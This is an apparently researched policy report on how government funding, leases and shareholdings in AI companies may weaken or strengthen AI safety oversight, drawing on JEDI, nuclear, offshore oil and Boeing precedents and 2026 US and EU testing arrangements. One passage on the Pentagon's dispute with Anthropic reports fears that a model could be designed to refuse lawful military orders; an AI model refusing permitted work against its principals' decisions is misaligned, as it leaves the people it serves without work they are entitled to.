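The researchers looked at what happened when a local politician suddenly died or resigned. A company can lose a connection this way without anything changing in its own business, so if it then gets worse terms, the connection was probably helping. Simply comparing connected and unconnected companies would prove little, because a well-run company might be good at both politics and bargaining.

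An earlier draft, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin's *Political Influence and Government Investment* (2016), used data on campaign contributions in close elections. Companies that gained influence won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight. Together, the two versions support the model in which companies bid low and renegotiate later. Officials should therefore be more careful about the rules for later contract changes when a well-connected company makes an unusually cheap offer for an AI data center.

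### The JEDI cloud contract

The defense contract most like an AI data center deal is the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI. In 2018 the Pentagon sought bids for this cloud computing contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It wanted a single supplier, and by 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft remained. Oracle, a losing bidder, complained that officials with ties to Amazon had rigged the process. Microsoft won in October 2019, and Amazon alleged that the White House had applied pressure against it.

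The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) found two breaches of ethics rules. Deap Ubhi, a product manager, worked on early plans for JEDI while negotiating a job at Amazon. He hid the talks, accepted the job in October 2017 and lied three times about what he was doing. Ubhi declined an interview on his lawyer's advice. The inspector general referred his case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

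Stacy Cummings, a senior procurement official, advised on whether to change the competition while she owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock. She had disclosed the shares but should have stayed out of the discussions. The inspector general considered her response but did not change the findings.

The report concluded that neither breach affected the award. That is convincing for Ubhi, since he left two years before the decision and his new employer lost. Cummings had little to gain. Even if the contract had raised Microsoft's share price by 1%, she would have made at most $500. Her holding exceeded the $15,000 that federal rules exempt automatically, but was at most a few times larger. Still, it shouldn't take a long investigation to find out that an official advising on a $10 billion contract owns shares in one of two bidders. Her disclosure form already listed the shares,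 but nobody acted on it in time.

The inspector general did not substantiate the misconduct allegations against five other former officials, including Defense Secretary James Mattis. One of the five, Victor Gavin, had recused himself from Amazon matters but attended a JEDI strategy meeting after accepting a job at the company. An ethics lawyer had approved his attendance without knowing that he had accepted the job. The inspector general said Gavin should have used better judgment, and Gavin agreed.

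The alleged pressure from the White House is harder to assess. A former aide to Mattis wrote that President Trump told the secretary to "screw Amazon" out of the contract. When investigators asked about contacts with the White House, the Pentagon's lawyers told several witnesses not to answer, citing a privilege for presidential communications. The White House later offered to allow some written answers, which its lawyers would review first. The inspector general refused because investigators couldn't ask follow-up questions or know which answers they would get.

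The officials who scored the bids said nobody had pressured them, and the White House didn't know who most of them were. This is fairly good evidence that the scoring was independent. But the inspector general could not determine what the administration had said to the Pentagon's leaders, who could have influenced the project in other ways.

The review found that officials followed the required process, but it didn't examine whether Microsoft had the better offer. Two months before the report came out, a federal judge had stopped work on the contract because Amazon was likely to prove that the Pentagon had evaluated part of Microsoft's proposal incorrectly. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon rejected the report's findings. In the memo *New allegations regarding DoD OIG JEDI review* (2021), staff of Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, also questioned them, calling it odd to find individual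 misconduct but no harm to the contracting process. But a person can break a rule without changing the result, so the unanswered questions about the White House are a better reason for doubt.

The report recommended that the Pentagon consider requiring written analysis, including any legal advice, to support key decisions on contracts above $112 million. This recommendation applies directly to AI data centers. The responsible officials didn't respond to the draft report. The recent rewrite of federal purchasing rules goes in the opposite direction by sometimes allowing officials to plan a purchase orally.

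The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021 after years of litigation, saying its needs had changed. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for individual orders under a replacement worth up to $9 billion.

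## How government backing can affect AI safety oversight

Favoritism in a contract like JEDI mostly costs money, but favoritism in AI safety oversight could do much more harm. This oversight consists of the testing, rules and enforcement meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI models. The governments responsible for it are also becoming landlords, customers and perhaps shareholders of the companies that develop those models. There is fairly good evidence from other industries that such a double role can weaken oversight, but the evidence from AI itself is much more limited.

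### How backing could change oversight

A government that owns shares in an AI company profits when the company grows quickly. Suppose the US government held the proposed 5% of OpenAI. If a safety agency delayed a model and the news cut the company's value by 2% from its March level, the government's stake would lose $852 million. If the agency instead fined OpenAI $1 billion, the stake might lose $50 million, but the treasury would collect the full $1 billion. A small stake therefore gives officials more reason to avoid delays than to avoid fines.

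Officials may also fear that a company they back will fail. If a safety agency blocked OpenAI's next model, OpenAI might struggle to pay its rent at Portsmouth, and lenders, builders and Ohio politicians would complain to the agency.

Another risk is that agencies come to depend on the companies they oversee. An agency may need a company's computers to run tests, its engineers to explain the results, and its permission to see a model before release. Agencies can also come to rely on cheap products. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged $150 million of technical services to the federal government and offered it a "free" security upgrade. The Trump administration has made similar deals for AI tools. Dudley also found that cloud companies pay the assessors who check their security for the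 government.

Staff ties could weaken or strengthen oversight. Testers who hope to join an AI company might overlook problems, or might try to impress the company by finding difficult ones.

Backing can also strengthen oversight, because a government can attach safety conditions to things companies want. In the 1980s, when most American carmakers were resisting airbags, the General Services Administration ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags for the federal fleet. Ford soon offered the airbags to ordinary buyers too. Similarly, an AI company that wants federal land might let government testers examine its models, even if no law requires it.

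### Agencies that promoted and regulated one industry

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage civilian nuclear power and also to protect the public from its dangers. The government also backed the industry financially, for example by limiting companies' liability for accidents.

In the mid-1960s, AEC experts updated an earlier study of the damage a severe reactor accident could do. The new estimates were much worse, with up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release them until 1973, and its internal records show that officials had worried about the public's reaction. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At hearings that began in 1972, some AEC experts questioned the agency's cooling rules and said it had discouraged them from speaking up. The agency held back safety information partly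 to protect the industry's image, which is strong evidence that its double role did harm.

In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and promotion. The AEC's old habits survived for a while, partly because the NRC inherited many of its employees. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

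More recent critics often accuse the NRC of excessive caution. It did not approve construction of any new reactor between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap. Still, an agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but not for useful plants that never get built. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

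The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, had a more direct financial interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In May 2010 the department's inspector general reported that staff at a Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from the industry. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company, and found no violations.

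A month before that report came out, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. MMS had approved a late change to BP's plan for closing the well on the same day BP requested it. It also had no rule requiring the pressure test that the crew misread. A presidential commission concluded that MMS had long put revenue ahead of safety.

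However, the companies on the rig made the fatal mistakes, and the gifts in Louisiana don't explain them. MMS was also short of engineers because it couldn't match oil companies' salaries, so it might have missed the same problems even without its double role. The Interior Department later separated leasing, revenue collection and safety inspection. In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

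The Boeing 737 MAX case is different because Congress had already removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote air travel in 1996. But the FAA still let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees said they perceived potential undue pressure.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but some FAA staff who needed to know about the change did not. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need.

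The Boeing 737 MAX case is better evidence about regulators' dependence on a company's information than about favoritism. The FAA grounded the MAX only after most other large regulators had, which looks like favoritism because Boeing was one of the largest US exporters and a major military supplier. But the FAA said it was waiting for data, and it acted soon after satellite data suggested that the two flights that crashed had behaved alike.

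### How regulators treat publicly owned utilities

The AEC, MMS and FAA cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a double role causes harm. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared thousands of American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, some owned by governments and others by private companies, that are subject to the same environmental rules.

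| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a high-priority air pollution violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaking health rules for drinking water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Breaking water testing and reporting rules | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Being fined after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
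| Facing any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Facing formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The air data cover about 4,100 power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them leniently, because only one of the three enforcement results is statistically significant. However, the difference in air pollution violations was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro added other types of facility to the comparison.

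Public managers may find it harder than private ones to pay for compliance, because they may need politicians to approve higher prices. Fines may also make less sense, since a fine on a city's water utility takes money from the people the regulator is protecting. Public bodies can also turn to powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost several legal fights over a dam but eventually won an exemption from Congress.

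These findings apply most directly to a data center that a government owns outright. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would have much less reason to avoid fining it. Public and private utilities may also differ in ways the statistics don't account for, such as how difficult their customers are to serve.

### Studies of AI companies' influence

The best direct evidence on AI comes from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how industry influences US policy. As far as they knew, none of the experts was working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

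| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' respect for companies' status or expertise | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but many were concerned about how much influence it had. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the form of capture that Stigler's theory made famous.

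The counts show which channels experts noticed, not how much each one changed policy. The interviews also took place before Stargate, the Intel deal and the leases of federal land, so they can't show whether government backing made capture more likely. Still, the experts said that companies often argue against regulation by warning that the US could lose an AI race with China, which is also the main official argument for supporting data centers. One expert predicted that the revolving door in AI could reach the scale of the defense industry's once regulators had real power.

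*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. It analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

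Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the view that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But a company's main advantage is probably what it knows about its own unreleased models, which it is unlikely to put in a public comment. The study also measured what evidence commenters supplied, but not whether that evidence changed any rule.

A third study, summarized in AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, sorts the industry's methods of influence into categories. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the study found many cases of public officials owning shares in companies subject to regulation. The researchers recommend binding rules for dealings between government and industry, like those some countries have for tobacco companies. A collection of cases can show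 that a problem exists, but not how common it is or whether it weakened a safety decision.

### The safety conditions that never took effect

The clearest American attempt to use government backing to improve AI safety lasted six months. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease out for AI data centers. Developers would have to maintain strong security and evaluate the national security risks of the models they developed there. They would also have to pay the project's full cost and supply enough clean power for it.

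Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025, in the executive order that now governs federal support for data centers. No company had signed a lease under Biden's terms, so those terms were never tested. Trump's order has no similar requirement to evaluate models.

A company could avoid the evaluations required by Biden's conditions by training its riskiest models on private land. The conditions might also have discouraged some bidders, though probably not many, since leading developers already test their own models and have good reasons to protect them from theft. The clean power requirement would have been much more expensive than the testing and security requirements.

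Officials can still negotiate safety terms for individual sites, such as Savannah River. But Amentum, the company signing the lease there, is not an AI developer, so any testing requirement would also have to bind the company that uses the computers.

### Who tests advanced models in the US

Until recently, the main federal AI testers worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. By November 2026, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Because the White House also promotes AI investment, this reporting arrangement brings testing and promotion closer together.

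Security agencies gained a larger role in AI oversight under an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

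The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) combines safety with the promotion of AI. In its opening section, Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump had been due to sign a broader draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Sacks has AI investments, but they may not have been the reason for his advice, since the administration already opposed heavy regulation.

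The White House finalized the testing framework on August 3 but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. The NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies had nevertheless read the framework, while most open-source developers had not.

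Some secrecy makes sense because if the exact tests became public, developers could train models to pass them and hackers could learn which methods worry the government. But these risks don't justify hiding who takes part, how many models the agencies have tested or how often they have asked for a delay. If a company helps shape rules that the public can't read, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether the rules are lenient.

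Another weakness is that the NSA's director helps set the standard for which models are dangerous enough to cover, then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers check the agencies' assessments. The centers don't depend on AI companies for money, because their contracts restrict outside work, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which might want access to the same models.

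The tests also measure only hacking ability, not other dangers such as help with biological weapons. Officials said in August that they would review only closed models, not those that anyone can download (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), but this could change.

### The government's interventions in model releases

In June 2026, before the framework was ready, the government held up models from two leading developers. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release it without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The first US export controls applied to an AI model made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable worldwide for most of the month. Access returned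 within days of the news that OpenAI was discussing giving the government shares.

These interventions are evidence that a government eager for AI growth will sometimes slow developers down. Officials intervened without a licensing law. The June order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses or advance approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Even so, a developer would find it hard to refuse a request from Lutnick, given his influence over exports and the power at Portsmouth.

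Safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI, which had been discussing a government stake for more than a year, faced a delay and a limited release. Anthropic, which was suing the government and had given no sign of joining the share plan, lost the use of its best models for weeks. Officials may have favored the friendlier company, or they may have thought Anthropic's models were more dangerous. Publishing the criteria and a summary of the test results would help distinguish between these explanations.

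When a government informally approves AI models while negotiating for shares in the companies that develop them, officials could also have a reason to delay a safe model, if the delay makes its developer more willing to offer shares.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also use its purchasing power against a company's safety limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

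The talks failed, and in February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which limits the use of Claude by other defense contractors and by the Defense Department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

Courts reached different conclusions about two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's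 design" to block military uses that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

The department has a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. A commander also can't rely on software that might refuse an order during a battle. But the department could have met that need by buying from another company. The designation went much further because it also affected what Anthropic could sell to other defense contractors.

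The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not whether the model passed a safety test. It still matters for oversight because other developers could see what happened to a supplier that refused to drop its limits. Companies that depend more on federal contracts or land may now be less willing to set such limits, though there isn't yet good evidence that any has changed its policy for this reason.

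### The European Commission as funder and enforcer

The European Commission provides money for the planned AI gigafactories and sits on the board that will choose the winners. It also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as requirements to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

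The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, belongs to the same department that handles much of the EU's funding for computing. But unlike the old AEC, it has a detailed law to enforce, and courts can review its decisions. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to dangerous models. The EU is buying computing time rather than shares, so it doesn't earn more when a developer grows.

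The Commission could still become dependent on the companies it regulates. A gigafactory may need a large American cloud company as a customer to pay its bills, and restricting that company's models could hurt the gigafactory. The Commission might also be lenient with European developers because it wants them to catch up. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned a former senior French official who lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have helped Mistral, a French developer he had co-founded. That lobbying took place before the gigafactory program, so governments may favor local companies even without giving them money.

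### Which effects the evidence supports

| Possible effect | Best evidence | How strong it is for AI |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that promotes an industry hides its dangers | AEC records and testimony | Plausible but not shown |
| Public revenue takes priority over safety | The inquiry into MMS | Plausible, especially with shares or chip license payments |
| Regulators go easy on what governments own | Konisky and Teodoro's data on fines | Weak for a small stake, stronger for full ownership |
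| Regulators miss dangers because they rely on the company | The 737 MAX | Fairly strong, since US testing depends on voluntary access |
| Officials delay releases without a licensing law | The cases of GPT-5.6 and the Claude models | Shown, though the motives are disputed |
| Purchasing power penalizes a company's own limits | The Anthropic dispute | Shown once, with courts divided on whether it was legal |
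| Conditions on backing make AI safer | Airbags in federal cars | Plausible, but Biden's terms never took effect |

No study has compared how strictly a government oversees AI companies it backs and those it doesn't. There are too few leading developers for a convincing statistical test. Internal records would probably be more informative. If testers recommended a delay and someone responsible for a lease or share deal overruled them, that would be strong evidence of harm to oversight. Testers should therefore record their advice before anyone working on the deal sees it.

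### Separate agencies, nonvoting shares and safety terms

Separating promotion from safety seems worthwhile, despite the mixed results at the NRC and the offshore safety bureau. A separate safety agency has its own records, budget and reasons to speak up, so the public is more likely to hear about a disagreement between the two. In the US, the Commerce Department is poorly suited to testing AI as long as it also licenses chip exports and takes shares in technology companies. Moving the testers wouldn't protect them from the president, who can remove most agency heads, but a law could require them to send their findings directly to Congress. The new agency would also need to pay enough to attract people who understand the models, or it would depend on companies as much as the old one did.

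Nonvoting shares stop officials from using votes to run a company, but the government still makes money when the share price rises, so it has a reason to be lenient. Holding the same percentage of every leading developer would reduce the temptation to favor one of them, but the government would still have a reason to be lenient with the whole industry. A passive fund would help more if safety officials had no part in managing it. A tax on profits would create even less of a conflict, because the government would own no shares that lose value the day officials delay a model.

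Safety terms in contracts are the best way to turn government backing into stronger oversight, but only if they are specific. The GSA's proposed rule for AI purchases shows how hard it can be to write workable terms. It drew more than 75 comments, many of them critical. Palantir objected to being held responsible for other companies' models, which it doesn't control. Nvidia warned that the rule would exclude publishers of free, downloadable models, who may have no relationship with the government and couldn't meet the rule's terms. Both companies have an interest in lighter rules, but terms that nobody can meet would not improve safety. The rule also requires "unbiased AI principles", a vague phrase that could let officials use contracts to influence a model's politics.

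A good lease would bind the AI developer as well as the landlord. It would cover the developer's most powerful models wherever they are trained, so the developer couldn't avoid testing by moving a risky project elsewhere. It could give independent testers access before release and require the developer to report serious incidents within a few days. It should set penalties that officials would be willing to use. Few officials would evict the main tenant of a $500 billion campus, but they might stop the tenant from expanding or reduce its access to new power until it complied.

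These terms would still depend on who is in office, because an administration that can add a safety condition can usually remove it. Congress could prevent that by setting minimum testing and incident reporting requirements for all leading developers, with or without government backing. Officials could then use leases and contracts to ask for more, but could not waive the minimum in return for shares or faster construction.
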